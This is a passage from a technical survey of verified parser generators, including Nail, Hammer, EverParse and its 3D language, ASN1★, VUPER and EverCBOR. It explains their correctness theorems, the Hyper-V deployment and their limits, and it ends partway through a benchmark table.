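`h_length_value` works only when the length comes immediately before the data. In many formats, other fields separate the two, or a header gives the position of data elsewhere in the file. *Nail* (Bangert and Zeldovich, 2014) criticized Hammer for this and presented a parser generator that lets a later part of the grammar refer to an earlier length field by name.

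Nail hides that field from the rest of the program. When Nail writes a message, it counts the items and fills in the length itself, so a programmer cannot change the data and forget to update the length. For an offset field, the parser is designed to jump to the stated position, parse the data there and return. The first prototype supported only lengths, but the full version of *Nail* also covers offsets, checksums and compressed data. Its developers used the full version to build a DNS server, which translates website names into network addresses.

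Nail also removes semantic actions, the functions that a programmer attaches to a grammar to convert the parser's results. In Hammer, the order number arrives as five separate characters, and the programmer must write code to turn them into 48,213. Bangert and Zeldovich object that programmers then describe the same structure three times, in the grammar, in the data types and in the code that connects the two. Nail derives the data types and the conversion from the grammar.

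Parsing the output of a Nail serializer returns the original data, but parsing a message and writing it out again can change its bytes, because a grammar can allow variable padding or white space that Nail discards. A format described in Nail can therefore be malleable, meaning that different bytes can represent the same data. Nail's guarantees also depend on its generator being free of bugs, and its developers offer no machine-checked proof of that.

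Apache Daffodil, an open-source tool, also lets later fields depend on earlier ones. It reads descriptions in the Data Format Description Language (DFDL), an industry standard based on XML. Cavanagh and Taylor wanted filters for the internal networks of military vehicles, so they compared Daffodil with Hammer and with Bison, a widely used parser generator for context-free grammars, whose notation they extended. They tested numbers in JSON, three types of drone message in the MAVLink protocol, and space packets:

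| Format | Tool | Lines of code | Named rules or types | Program size (KB) | Time for all tests (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON numbers | Bison | 8 | 8 | 21.6 | 0.088 |
| JSON numbers | Hammer | 21 | 8 | 193.2 | 0.128 |
| JSON numbers | Daffodil | 153 | 12 | none | none |
| MAVLink | Bison | 337 | 251 | 247 | 109.8 |
| MAVLink | Hammer | 372 | 247 | 215 | 113.6 |
| MAVLink | Daffodil | 906 | 110 | 819 | 115.2 |
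| Space packets | Hammer | 97 | 19 | 199 | 0.375 |
| Space packets | Daffodil | 124 | 8 | 35,083 | 0.901 |

Daffodil could not generate a C parser for JSON numbers, and Cavanagh and Taylor had to modify its generator to handle MAVLink. They conclude that the generator is not yet mature enough for this use. They left Bison out of the space-packet test because their version works only on whole bytes.

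Daffodil needed less than half as many named types for MAVLink because its description could refer back to the header. The second version of MAVLink drops empty bytes from the end of a message, so a payload can have many lengths, and the Bison and Hammer grammars listed each length separately. The Hammer grammar used only sequences, choices and ranges, so we can infer little from its 247 rules about how much Hammer's length combinator could have saved. The comparison measured size and speed, but not how many invalid messages each parser accepted.

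Hammer's best-known industrial use is for DNP3, a complicated protocol that electricity companies use to control equipment. Researchers built a DNP3 parser with it, along with a proxy that can filter messages on their way to a device. According to LangSec's *The Tower of Babel*, the parser withstood fuzzing (automated testing with many malformed inputs), while other implementations failed. The result is encouraging, but it comes from the people who built the parser.

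The US defence research agency DARPA lists Hammer among the recommended tools on the page for *Safe Documents*, its programme on secure file formats. Bratus's guidance from that programme, *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake, Data Modeling, and Data Design*, requires developers to model formats down to the bytes sent over the network, and recommends generating the parsing code from the model.

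### The missing proof

Hammer is a C library that has not been formally verified. No one has proved that its code is correct or that the parsers it produces match their grammars. Cavanagh and Taylor nevertheless call these parsers "provably correct by construction", but cite no proof. The leaflet for Riverside Research's *PACMAN*, a Hammer parser for military radio messages, says the parser will "formally ensure that packets are bug-free". No parser can do that, because a well-formed packet can still carry the wrong command.

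A grammar's main advantage is that it is easier to review. Someone who knows the warehouse format can compare the four-line grammar with the format's written description much faster than they could check a hand-written parser. But they still have to trust that `h_length_value` works as documented. To prove that it does, someone would have to define which inputs each combinator should accept and show that the C code accepts exactly those. EverParse, a newer toolkit, attaches such proofs to its combinators.

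Hammer's users have reported bugs of the kind that such a proof is meant to rule out. Ecosyste.ms' *UpstandingHackers/hammer issues and pull requests* lists a crash of the DNS example on a malformed packet, a recursive pattern that exhausted the stack, and a fix for a missing end-of-input check in the LL(k) backend. In another report, the GLR backend reached code that its developers had marked as unreachable. The DNS crash may come from the example's code rather than the library. Some reports are still open, but developers have also maintained Hammer in a separate repository, so those bugs may have been fixed there.

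Other parsing libraries have similar problems. At the 2021 LangSec workshop, Paranjpe and Tan presented Bohemia, a tool that rewrites a grammar in ways that should not change the result on a given input, then checks whether the parser behaves differently. It found bugs in several libraries, which they do not name in their abstract.

*MicroHammer*, a smaller version of Hammer from the research organisation Riverside Research, leaves less code to trust. It keeps only the Packrat backend, runs only on Linux and drops the bindings for other programming languages. Its developers wanted code that is easier to maintain and easier for newcomers to learn. They do not claim to have verified it, but a smaller library should be easier to verify, which is why Anderson wanted reference monitors to be small.

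An open request on Hammer's issue list proposes verifying the library with Frama-C, a tool that checks C code against conditions written into it, but the list shows no finished proof. The closest completed work is on Microparse, a separate toolkit that generates C parsers for small devices from parts much like Hammer's. In *A Secure Parser Generation Framework for IoT Protocols on Microcontrollers*, Ali and Smith present Microparse and use Frama-C to verify that its library functions always finish and access only the memory they should.

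Ali and Smith installed a Microparse parser on a Bluetooth device with 16 kilobytes of memory. It made the device's software 5% larger and rejected all the malformed packets they sent, including ones with invalid types and very large lengths. Their proof does not show that the functions accept the right inputs, and it does not cover the compiler that turns a format description into C. A Microparse parser could therefore misread a length even though the proof is correct.

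## How EverParse proves a parser correct

EverParse is an open-source toolkit that generates parsers from format descriptions, with machine-checked proofs that the parsers match those descriptions. Developers mainly from Microsoft Research built it for Project Everest, a collaboration with Inria, Carnegie Mellon University and others on verified software for secure communication. One of the developers, Antoine Delignat-Lavaud, had found the signature flaw in NSS in 2014. Ramananandro, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues presented the first version in *EverParse* (2019). They designed it for messages that a program authenticates with a signature or hash.

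### A parser as a function

An EverParse proof starts with a parser specification, which is a mathematical function *p* from bytes to one of two results. Either *p* fails, or it returns a value *v* and the number *n* of bytes it consumed. In F*, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant, the type looks roughly like this:

```
parser t = bytes -> option (t & nat)
```

Here `t` is the type of the value, `option` allows for failure, `&` forms a pair, and `nat` is a non-negative whole number. The function is pure, so its result depends only on the bytes and running it has no side effects.

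Suppose the shop sends refunds as two four-byte numbers, the price paid and the amount to refund, both in cents and with the lowest byte first. A refund of $25.00 on a $40.00 lamp is then `A0 0F 00 00 C4 09 00 00` in hexadecimal. The specification turns these bytes into the value (4000, 2500) and the number of bytes read, 8. It gives the same result if more bytes follow, and it fails if there are fewer than eight.

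The specification also defines the format. The valid encodings of a refund are simply the bytes that *p* turns into that refund. The first theorem says that parsing undoes serializing. For a serializer *s* and every value *v*:

```
p(s(v)) = (v, length of s(v))
```

The second theorem says that each value has only one encoding, so the format is non-malleable. For any two inputs *b₁* and *b₂*:

```
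if p(b₁) = (v, n₁) and p(b₂) = (v, n₂),
then n₁ = n₂, and b₁ and b₂ have the same first n₁ bytes
```

Together, the theorems also show that a program can parse a message and write it out again without changing a byte, which Nail does not guarantee. Suppose *p*(*b*) = (*v*, *n*). The first theorem implies that *s*(*v*) also parses to *v*, and the second then implies that *s*(*v*) is identical to the first *n* bytes of *b*.

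This mattered for Bitcoin payments. Bitcoin identifies a transaction by a hash of its bytes, and its early rules allowed several encodings of the same signature. Other people could therefore re-encode a payment so that it went through under a different identifier, and the sender might think it had failed. An analysis that Ramananandro and colleagues cite found that about 30,000 transactions, totaling 300,000 bitcoins, had changed identifiers in this way in February 2014.

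### How the proofs combine

EverParse relies on LowParse, a library of parser combinators that come with their own proofs, because proving these theorems from scratch for every format would take far too long. When a programmer combines two parsers, F* only has to check that they meet the combinator's conditions.

The simplest example is the pair parser, which runs *p₁*, then runs *p₂* on the remaining bytes, and returns both values. If *p₁* and *p₂* are non-malleable, so is the pair parser. If two inputs both give (*v₁*, *v₂*), then *p₁* returned *v₁* both times and, being non-malleable, consumed the same bytes both times. The same is true of *p₂* and *v₂*, so the two inputs agree on every byte that the pair parser consumed.

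The serializer for a pair writes *s₁*(*v₁*) followed by *s₂*(*v₂*). To prove that parsing recovers the pair, we must show that *p₁* stops at the end of *s₁*(*v₁*). The first theorem covers only the case where *s₁*(*v₁*) is the whole input, but here *s₂*(*v₂*) follows it. LowParse therefore requires *p₁* to have the prefix property, which means that if *p₁* succeeds after consuming *n* bytes, it must return the same result on every input that starts with those *n* bytes.

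The shop's warehouse messages would lack the prefix property without the colon after the order number, because a length byte of 52 would be read as another digit. Hammer would still build a parser for such messages, but F* would reject the corresponding pair serializer. If the first parser includes the colon, it always stops there, so it has the prefix property.

A parser that repeats until the input ends also lacks the prefix property, but a length field fixes this. LowParse's combinator for variable-length data reads the length, cuts the input to that many bytes, and requires the inner parser to use all of them. Bytes after the cut cannot affect the result, so the combined parser has the prefix property even if the inner parser does not.

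Other combinations would break non-malleability. Ramananandro and colleagues give the example of a parser that reads one byte and always returns zero, so 256 different inputs produce the same value. A LowParse parser therefore can't ignore padding, which must either have fixed contents or become part of the value.

### From the specification to running code

The parser specification never runs in the finished program, because it would copy data and build lists at every step. For each specification combinator, LowParse therefore has matching low-level code in Low*, a part of F* that translates easily into C. The most important piece is the validator, which checks a message where it lies in memory. The third theorem connects it to the specification:

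```
started at position i, the validator returns i + n
exactly when p succeeds on the bytes from i onwards and consumes n of them
```

In all other cases, the validator returns an error code.

Project Everest's current manual, *3d*, lists further guarantees about how the validator runs. The validator never accesses memory out of bounds or after the program has released it, and its arithmetic never overflows. It leaves the input unchanged and reserves no memory on the heap, the region from which programs request space as they run.

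The specification always terminates, because F* accepts it only if it gives a result for every input. The manual does not list termination as a separate guarantee for the C code, but an endless loop is hard to write because EverParse's current input language has no recursion and LowParse's list parser fails if an element takes up no bytes, so a list cannot have more elements than bytes.

After validation, a program can use two more kinds of verified function. An accessor finds the position of a field, and a reader loads a number from that position. Ramananandro and colleagues illustrate this with the first message that a browser sends under TLS, the protocol that protects web connections. The message lists the encryption methods that the browser supports. To count them, an ordinary parser builds four lists and uses only one. The low-level code skips two fixed-length fields, uses a length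 byte to skip a third, and reads the length of the list. It then halves that length to get the count, because each entry takes two bytes.

F* allows these functions only on data that has already passed validation. An ordinary C program can call them in any order, so its programmer has to make sure validation comes first.

In the 2019 version, a program called QuackyDucky translates format descriptions into F* from the C-like notation that many internet standards use. QuackyDucky has not been proven correct, but F* checks all the code it generates, so a bug in QuackyDucky cannot make F* accept a parser that violates the theorems.

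### A refund in 3D

Swamy, Ramananandro and colleagues (2022), in *Hardening Attack Surfaces with Formally Proven Binary Format Parsers*, introduced a second input language, called 3D for "Dependent Data Descriptions". They wanted C programmers to be able to use it without learning F*, so it closely resembles C type definitions. The shop's refund looks like this:

```
entrypoint typedef struct _refund {
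  UINT32 paid;
  UINT32 amount { amount <= paid };
} refund;
```

`UINT32` is a 32-bit number that cannot be negative, so this format cannot represent a refund of minus $25. The condition in braces limits one field based on the value of another. But the sender supplies both numbers, so the condition doesn't show that the customer paid that price. `entrypoint` makes EverParse generate a function that other code can call.

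EverParse translates the description into F* and interprets it in three ways. As a type, it is the set of pairs in which the amount is no greater than the price. As a parser specification, it reads two numbers and fails if the second is greater than the first. As a validator, it is a low-level procedure that performs the same check. Swamy and colleagues proved once, for every well-formed 3D description, that the validator matches the parser specification and that the specification returns values of the right type. Someone who defines a new format therefore doesn't have to write any proofs.

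F* still has to check that each description is well formed, and it passes most of the logic to Z3, an SMT solver, which decides logical formulas automatically. Suppose the shop adds a `shipping` field and wants to limit the total refund to $100. The condition `amount + shipping <= 10000` looks right, but Z3 cannot prove that the addition never overflows, so F* rejects the description. Project Everest's language reference recommends a different form for such conditions:

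```
amount <= 10000 && shipping <= 10000 - amount
```

F* checks the second half assuming the first half holds, so Z3 only has to prove that 10000 − `amount` is not negative when `amount` is at most 10000.

Next, F* simplifies the validator for this particular format, working out in advance every step that depends only on the description. A tool called KaRaMeL translates the result into C. Shortened, the code for the two-field refund does the following:

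```
if (length - pos < 4) return NOT_ENOUGH_DATA;
paid = Load32Le(input + pos);
if (length - pos - 4 < 4) return NOT_ENOUGH_DATA;
amount = Load32Le(input + pos + 4);
if (amount > paid) return CONSTRAINT_FAILED;
return pos + 8;
```

The real output is longer and includes comments to help reviewers follow it. If the description is in a file called `Refund.3d`, the shop's software calls `RefundCheckRefund` with the address and length of the message, and the function returns true if the bytes start with a valid refund. Extra bytes after the eighth don't make it fail, and the theorem about unique encodings doesn't cover them. The programmer has to rule out leftover data, as with Hammer's `h_end_p`.

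The shop's checker also needs the amount itself. An author can attach an action to a field, such as `{:act *out = amount; }`, which copies the value out as soon as the field has passed validation. F* proves that an action is memory-safe and writes only to the locations listed in the description, but not that it copies the right value. If the author wrote `paid` instead of `amount`, EverParse would still verify the code, and the checker would receive $40 as the refund amount.

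### Reading shared memory once

Even a correct check doesn't protect the payment system if the message can change afterwards. Programs that exchange a lot of data often share memory to avoid copying. Suppose the sender of a refund can still write to the memory that the shop's checker is reading. The checker reads an amount of 2500, approves it, and then reads the amount again to pass it on. If the sender has changed it in between, the payment system receives an unchecked amount.

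Programmers call this a double fetch. If the value is a length, it can also cause a memory error, because the program checks one length and then uses another. Ordinary tests are likely to miss the bug, since it appears only when another program changes the value between the two reads.

EverParse validators solve the problem by reading each byte at most once. Copying the whole message before checking it would also work, but it takes time. The validators' proofs treat the input as a stream, and reading a byte uses up the permission to read it, so F* would reject a validator that read the same byte twice. Checking that enough bytes remain doesn't count as reading them. In the refund example, the validator keeps `paid` in a local variable for the later comparison.

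The sender can still change the message while the validator is reading it, so the validator may read the start of one message and the end of another. Swamy and colleagues point out that the sender gains nothing from this, because it could have sent that mixture in the first place. Any values the validator copied out have passed its checks together.

This protection covers only the validator's own reads. For long fields, an action can return a pointer into the original input instead of a copy. According to Project Everest's manual, the application is then responsible for avoiding double fetches through that pointer.

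### Size and speed in 2019

Ramananandro and colleagues tested the first version of EverParse on three formats. They wrote the descriptions for QuackyDucky, which generated the rest:

| Format | Description (lines) | Generated F* (lines) | Time to verify | Generated C (lines) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLS, versions 1.0 to 1.3 | 1,601 | 69,534 | 46 min | 192,229 |
| Bitcoin blocks | 31 | 1,925 | 1 min 56 s | 1,344 |
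| Contents of RSA signatures | 117 | 4,452 | 2 min 14 s | 3,368 |

LowParse itself has another 32,210 lines of F*, which take about three minutes to verify.

The Bitcoin validator processed 10,001 blocks about 30 times as fast as the standard Bitcoin software. The comparison favors EverParse because the standard software also builds data structures for later use, while the validator only checks the bytes. Ramananandro and colleagues do not claim that the test represents real use. In a complete TLS program, the generated high-level parsers raised the rate from 49.8 to 53.3 requests per second. For RSA signatures, EverParse wrote the encoded contents four times as fast as the widely used mbedTLS library, but checking a signature took about as long as before because cryptography takes most of that time. A verified parser can evidently be fast enough, although it won't make a typical program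 noticeably faster.

The signature parser also rejected all the variants of Bleichenbacher's forgery that the team tried.

Writing the TLS descriptions revealed problems in the standard. One message can contain any of several kinds of data but has no field identifying the kind, so the receiver has to know it from earlier messages. Other researchers had already found an attack in which a program misread one kind as another. EverParse can handle such a message only if the program supplies the kind, and its guarantee depends on the program supplying the right one. QuackyDucky could not express the original message behind Heartbleed, because the length of its padding depends on a field outside the message.

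### The Hyper-V deployment

EverParse's best-documented industrial use is in Hyper-V, Microsoft's software for running several virtual machines on one computer. Its Virtual Switch component passes packets between these machines and the network. Virtual Switch runs in the Windows kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system, but a customer may control the virtual machine that sends the packets. A parsing flaw could let that customer take over the host computer. Some packets also sit in memory shared by the host and the virtual machine, which makes double fetches a danger.

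In work that began in the summer of 2019, researchers and product engineers described the messages of four protocols in 3D, using 137 structures, 22 unions and 30 enumerations. EverParse verifies the descriptions and generates the C code in 82 seconds. In the 2023 talk *EverParse*, Ramananandro says this took five minutes before the team introduced the single proof for all 3D descriptions.

The talk gives the size as about 6,000 lines of specification and 30,000 lines of C. Swamy and colleagues list 5,026 and 23,450 lines for Virtual Switch, counting header files. They also list seven standard protocols, including TCP, that were not yet in production, which bring the totals to 5,845 and 29,496 lines. The talk's rounded figures may include these protocols.

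Most of the effort went into finding out what the formats were. Some of the protocols were proprietary and had no written specification, and the descriptions had to stay compatible with older versions. Ramananandro estimates in a 2025 talk, *From Legacy to Verified Parsers with AI*, that the specification took about one person-year.

The product team required readable C code and less than 2% overhead in processor cycles per byte. The verified parsers met both conditions. In some configurations they were slightly faster than the old code because they did not have to copy data before checking it.

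A separate security team reviewed the code and fuzzed the parsers, and the fuzzing found no bugs in them. Several existing fuzzers stopped being useful because the new parsers rejected their malformed packets before they reached the code behind the parsers. The engineers began using the 3D descriptions to help the fuzzers produce well-formed packets.

Omar Cardona, the team's engineering lead, says in Microsoft Research's 2021 post *EverParse* that the team could not have handled so many complex messages by hand in the time available. EverParse is now part of the standard Windows build, and product engineers change the descriptions themselves when they add features.

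During one large reorganisation of the descriptions, the team proved in F* that the new versions had the same meaning as the old ones. The current manual describes an automated comparison, in which Z3 searches for a message that one 3D description accepts and another rejects. If Z3 proves that no such message exists in either direction, the two descriptions accept exactly the same inputs, although their actions may still copy out different values. This could rule out some parser disagreements, but only if both programs have 3D descriptions.

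3D's conditions can't fully express the format of one Virtual Switch message. The message contains two lists, and each entry in the first records how many entries in the second belong to it. The engineers wrote actions that keep a running count and reject the message if the numbers don't match. The proof shows that these actions are memory-safe, but not that they count correctly.

The deployment is good evidence that verified parsers can meet the demands of a major commercial product. It is weaker evidence of how many attacks they have prevented, because Microsoft has not published its detailed security tests or performance measurements, and the available accounts come from people who worked on the project.

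In *EverParse*, a 2025 talk to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many internet standards, Ramananandro reports that the tool now also protects three other areas of Windows networking, as well as eBPF for Windows, a system for running small programs inside the kernel. The talk gives no sizes for these newer uses. It describes work on TCP and similar formats as still in progress, and covers experiments in which language models write the 3D descriptions.

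### What EverParse asks its users to trust

EverParse's guarantee depends on F*, Z3, KaRaMeL and the C compiler working correctly. A bug in F* or Z3 could cause it to accept an invalid proof, and a bug in KaRaMeL or the compiler could make the compiled program behave differently from the verified code. Users can choose CompCert, a C compiler with its own correctness proof, but the Bitcoin validator ran 42% slower with it than with ordinary optimising compilers. Ramananandro and colleagues fuzzed the version built with an ordinary compiler with more than 21 million inputs and found no bugs.

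With 3D, users must also trust the front end that turns the C-like text into F*. If it translated `<=` as `<`, EverParse would produce a correct proof about the wrong format.

Ramananandro and colleagues argue that a mistake in the format description cannot harm security, because at worst the program becomes incompatible with others that use the correct format. This is reasonable for a format like TLS, where separate code decides what to do with each message, but not for a refund checker that relies on a condition like `amount <= paid`, which whoever writes the description might forget to include.

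The programmer who connects the generated code to the rest of the application also bears some responsibility. An action can call ordinary C functions, which EverParse does not verify. Programs that receive data in pieces can supply their own functions for reading it, which must also be correct. One time-saving option checks only whether the 3D file has changed, so programmers can edit the generated C code without EverParse detecting it. The manual warns that this voids all the guarantees.

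EverParse also gives no general guarantee about timing. A validator's running time can depend on the message's contents, so an attacker who measures that time might learn something about secret data.

### Formats that do not fit

A validator reads its input once, from start to end, which makes some formats with offset fields hard to validate. One Virtual Switch message has an offset to a table further on, and 3D handles it by treating the bytes in between as padding. But a PDF file normally has an index near its end that gives the positions of earlier objects, and a validator cannot go back to check them. Two fields that share the same bytes cause a similar problem. Newer versions of 3D can follow pointers to data elsewhere in memory, but they still read each input byte at most once.

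In 2019, LowParse supported only non-malleable formats. This ruled out Protocol Buffers and MessagePack, two common formats for exchanging data, at least in their default forms. Ramananandro and colleagues expected this requirement to be easy to relax, but relaxing it would mean giving up the theorem about unique encodings.

3D also lacks recursion, so it cannot describe data whose nesting has no fixed limit. The Virtual Switch engineers generally avoided recursion anyway, because it can exhaust the stack. *Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic* (Ramananandro, Ebner and colleagues, 2025) has since added support for some recursive formats to EverParse through a separate library.

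Finally, EverParse works on binary formats, but many web requests are text. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) uses 3D to check web requests, but a separate verified program must first convert the text into binary. The shop's original refund request is in JSON, so 3D could not parse it directly.

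## Verified parsers for certificates, telecom messages and CBOR

EverParse's 3D language suits binary messages with a fairly flat layout. But certificates contain many optional fields, phone networks pack their messages bit by bit, and JSON-like data such as CBOR can nest without limit. Researchers have since built verified parsers for all three. Each format required new proof techniques, and the phone network messages also required a weaker theorem.

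### At most one encoding per certificate

DER's designers meant every value to have a single encoding, and certificate signatures rely on this. *ASN1★* (Ni, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2022) gave the first machine-checked proof that DER has this property, called non-malleability. The proof is written in F* and builds on EverParse's combinators.

Optional fields caused much of the difficulty. Suppose the shop adds two fields to its ASN.1 refund:

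```
Refund ::= SEQUENCE {
    order   INTEGER,
    amount  INTEGER,
    fee     [0] IMPLICIT INTEGER DEFAULT 0,
    reason  [1] IMPLICIT INTEGER OPTIONAL
}
```

The numbers in brackets give the last two fields their own tags, 80 and 81 in hexadecimal. If the parser finds tag 81 after the amount, the fee is missing, and therefore zero, and a reason follows. This one tag gives information about two fields, whereas a tag usually corresponds to one value. Ni and colleagues therefore wrote combinators that pass an unused tag on to the next field. Another new combinator handles messages that end early, where the missing bytes stand for default values.

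Default values can also break non-malleability. A sender could leave out a fee of zero or write it as `80 01 00`, and both messages would mean the same refund. DER forbids the second form, so an ASN1★ parser rejects it.

Some definitions are ambiguous no matter how carefully a program parses them. If `fee` and `reason` were both optional integers with the ordinary integer tag, a single extra integer could be either field. ASN.1 prohibits such definitions, and F* rejects them in ASN1★.

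The main theorem, proved in about 6,000 lines of F*, is that every well-formed definition gives a non-malleable parser. This means that each value has at most one encoding, but not that it has at least one, so a parser that rejected everything would also satisfy the theorem. The tests therefore matter more than usual. Ni and colleagues report that their certificate parser correctly handled all of the more than 10,000 certificates they tested, as well as about 2,000 mostly malformed ones from fuzzing. They also tested a second parser on about 4,000 real lists of revoked certificates.

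ASN1★ does not support `SET`, a rarely used kind of record whose fields DER sorts by tag. Someone also has to rewrite each ASN.1 definition in ASN1★'s notation, and only tests show that the two match. The parsers are unoptimised OCaml code. For now they are better suited to checking OpenSSL's parser than to replacing it.

### Phone messages and unknown extensions

Phone networks use another set of ASN.1 rules, the Unaligned Packed Encoding Rules (UPER), to save radio bandwidth. UPER drops the tags and ignores byte boundaries, so a number from 1 to 8 takes only three bits. Cars also use UPER to broadcast their position or warn of hazards. *VUPER* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that generates verified UPER parsers and serializers in the proof assistant Rocq. An earlier verified parser for vehicle messages limited the length of its input, to 37 bytes in one case, and did not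 support extensions.

Extensions let old and new equipment communicate. An ASN.1 definition can contain three dots to show where later versions may add fields. Of about 2,500 message types in one version of the main 5G control protocol, more than 500 have this marker. Suppose the shop's first UPER format holds only a reason code:

```
Refund ::= SEQUENCE {
    reason  INTEGER (1..8),
    ...
}
```

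Reason 3 takes four bits, `0 010`. The first bit shows that no extensions follow, and the other three contain the reason minus one. Version 2 adds a yes-or-no field, `express`, which tells the payment system to skip its usual waiting period. An express refund then takes 28 bits:

| Bits | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | extensions follow |
| 010 | reason 3 |
| 0000000 | one extension in the list |
| 1 | that extension is present |
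| 00000001 | it takes one byte |
| 10000000 | `express` is true, followed by padding |

A version 1 parser reads the reason, uses the length to skip the extension, and returns a refund with reason 3. If the program writes that refund out again, it produces the four-bit message. EverParse's theorems rule this out, because they imply that parsing a message and writing it out again reproduces it exactly.

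Zhou and colleagues therefore have the parser return a flag that shows whether the message matches the parser's version. They prove that parsing undoes serializing, as in EverParse, and add two theorems for the other direction:

- **Strong injection:** if the flag says the versions match, writing the value out again reproduces the original bits.
- **Weak injection:** whatever the flag says, the serializer can write the value out as a valid message, given enough space and a message within VUPER's size limit. The bits may differ from the original.

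Weak injection still excludes malformed values. For example, a number from 1 to 6 takes three bits, which leaves two bit patterns without a meaning. If the parser accepted one of them, the serializer could not write the result.

Strong injection alone does not guarantee that each value has only one encoding. A format could encode a value one way near the start of a message and another way further on, and both encodings would survive a round trip. To exclude this, Zhou and colleagues also prove that the serializer's output does not depend on its position in the message.

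None of these theorems makes it safe for a checker to ignore the flag. If the shop's checker knows only version 1 and the payment system knows version 2, the checker can approve an express refund without reading the `express` field. The checker could refuse all flagged messages, but then it would also block harmless ones from any sender that upgraded first. Zhou and colleagues decided against such a rule for phone networks because it would stop older and newer equipment from communicating with each other.

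VUPER's compiler translates ASN.1 definitions into Rocq, using combinators that the team has verified. The framework has about 12,000 lines of Rocq and the compiler about 1,800 lines of OCaml, and together they took four to five person-months. The compiler is unverified. Zhou and colleagues argue that verifying it would add little, because the parsers it produces define what an ASN.1 definition means. This argument is only partly convincing, because if the compiler mistranslated a range, the proof would be correct but about the wrong format. The same is true of 3D's front end.

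Users also have to trust Rocq's translation of the parser into OCaml. The translation replaces Rocq's unlimited whole numbers with machine integers, so the team capped the basic bit fields at 48 bits to avoid overflow. The resulting parser takes about four times as long as parsers written in C.

### What VUPER found in other parsers

VUPER's developers mainly intend it as a reference for testing other software. They compared it with 11 parsers, including ones extracted from the modem software of the Samsung Galaxy S21 and Google Pixel 6, and found 20 kinds of deviation from the standard.

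Testers can also compare ordinary parsers with one another, but this misses any mistake that all of them make. Four of the 20 kinds of mistake appeared in every parser tested. On five open-source parsers for vehicle messages, VUPER revealed 14 kinds. Comparing those parsers with one another revealed only five of the 14, and an existing generator of invalid messages revealed two.

Many of the departures only let a parser accept an unnecessarily long encoding, but some had worse effects. One open-source phone program accepted lists of more than six networks, although the standard allows at most six, and crashed when it tried to report that it had selected one beyond the sixth. Another program, srsRAN, misread some messages with unknown extensions and could select the wrong encryption key, which cut the connection.

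The team also ran VUPER on 186,398 messages recorded from real 4G and 5G equipment. It accepted all but 3,906, which came from a single operator and made up 21% of that operator's sample. Each rejected message included a default value that the standard says to omit. VUPER was right to reject these messages, but the other parsers accepted them. A phone running VUPER would have ignored a fifth of what this operator sent. Anyone who puts a strict parser in front of existing systems risks the same problem.

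Maintainers disagreed about how strict a parser should be. The developers of asn1c, a widely used open-source tool, fixed the missing range and size checks. But they defended accepting alternative encodings, citing the long-standing internet principle that receivers should be lenient. They added an optional strict mode but kept lenient parsing as the default.

### Separation logic and the pair accessor

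PulseParse, a library that Ramananandro and colleagues presented in 2025, adds support for nested data to EverParse. It reuses many of EverParse's parser specifications but verifies the low-level code differently, using separation logic. This logic is used to reason about which part of a program may use which part of memory.

The pair accessor is a small example. It takes the bytes of a pair and returns the location of each half. Suppose array `a` holds the eight-byte refund from the 3D example, with the price *v₁* followed by the amount *v₂*. The accessor's specification states what must be true before and after it runs:

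```
before:  a holds (v1, v2)
run:     (a1, a2) = access_pair(a)
after:   (a1 holds v1 * a2 holds v2)
         * ((a1 holds v1 * a2 holds v2) -* a holds (v1, v2))
```

A statement like "`a` holds (*v₁*, *v₂*)" also expresses ownership, so no other part of the program may change those bytes while they are owned. The star means "and separately", so `a1` and `a2` cannot overlap. The symbol `-*`, called a magic wand, means that a program can give up its ownership of the two halves to get the whole array back.

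The accessor copies nothing. `a1` is the first four bytes of `a`, and `a2` is the last four. While a program uses the halves, it cannot change `a` as a whole, because it has exchanged ownership of `a` for ownership of the halves. In EverParse's older proofs, programmers had to track numerical positions in the input. The accessor's specification doesn't mention positions, which simplifies proofs about programs that use it.

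### Nested data without a growing stack

A parser that calls itself for each nested value can run out of stack, as OpenSSL 0.9.6k did. PulseParse avoids this for formats in which each item consists of a header followed only by the items directly inside it, and the header gives their number. The validator then needs only a counter of the items left to read, which starts at one. At each header, the validator subtracts one for that item and adds the number of items directly inside it.

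CBOR (Concise Binary Object Representation), a binary relative of JSON and an internet standard since 2020, has this structure. The nested list [48213, [2500, 0]] takes nine bytes in CBOR:

| Bytes | Meaning | Items still expected |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 1 |
| 82 | list of two items | 1 − 1 + 2 = 2 |
| 19 BC 55 | 48213 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| 82 | list of two items | 1 − 1 + 2 = 2 |
| 19 09 C4 | 2500 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
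| 00 | 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

The list is valid because the counter reaches zero. A list nested ten thousand levels deep would also need only one counter, so the validator doesn't need a depth limit.

An attacker could also try to make the counter overflow, since a nine-byte header can specify 2⁶⁴ − 1 items. Every item takes at least one byte, so the validator rejects the message as soon as the number of items still to be read exceeds the number of bytes left.

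The proof shows that this loop accepts exactly the same inputs as a recursive specification. It doesn't cover stack use, which the logic cannot express. Ramananandro and colleagues base their claim about stack use on the fact that the code contains only loops and no recursive functions. The protection covers only the validator, so an application that processes the data recursively can still exhaust its own stack.

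CBOR also allows lists of unstated length that end with a stop marker. If a sender nests these inside ordinary lists, a validator has to track how many items remain at each level, so its memory use grows with the nesting depth. Ramananandro and colleagues chose not to support lists of unstated length.

### Exactly one encoding in CBOR

EverCBOR is a verified CBOR library built with PulseParse. In CBOR, the shop's original refund takes 20 bytes, with its order number and amount as named entries. CBOR allows longer forms for numbers and lengths and lets the entries appear in any order. The refund therefore has 2,250 possible encodings (5 × 5 × 3 × 5 × 3 × 2), not counting those that use indefinite lengths. The deterministic version of CBOR permits only one, because it requires the shortest form of every number and length and sorts entries by the bytes of their keys.

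Duplicate keys made the proof harder. If a refund had two entries called "amount", two programs could use different ones, as browsers and certificate authorities did with repeated common names. JSON has the same problem. In CBOR, a key can be a collection of entries, so checking whether two keys are equal may mean comparing nested collections whose entries can be in any order. Sorting solves this, because the validator then only has to check that each key's bytes come strictly after the previous key's, which also rules out duplicates.

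Ramananandro and colleagues proved that every item in their model of CBOR has exactly one deterministic encoding, which is more than Ni and colleagues proved for DER. The model leaves out floating-point numbers, which F* does not support, but the shop could still send its amounts as whole numbers of cents.

F* verifies EverCBOR in ten minutes on 24 processor cores, and KaRaMeL translates it into C or Rust. The team compared code from EverCDDL, a parser generator built on EverCBOR, with QCBOR and TinyCBOR, two common unverified C libraries:

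| Test | Verified code | QCBOR | TinyCBOR |
|---|---|---|---|
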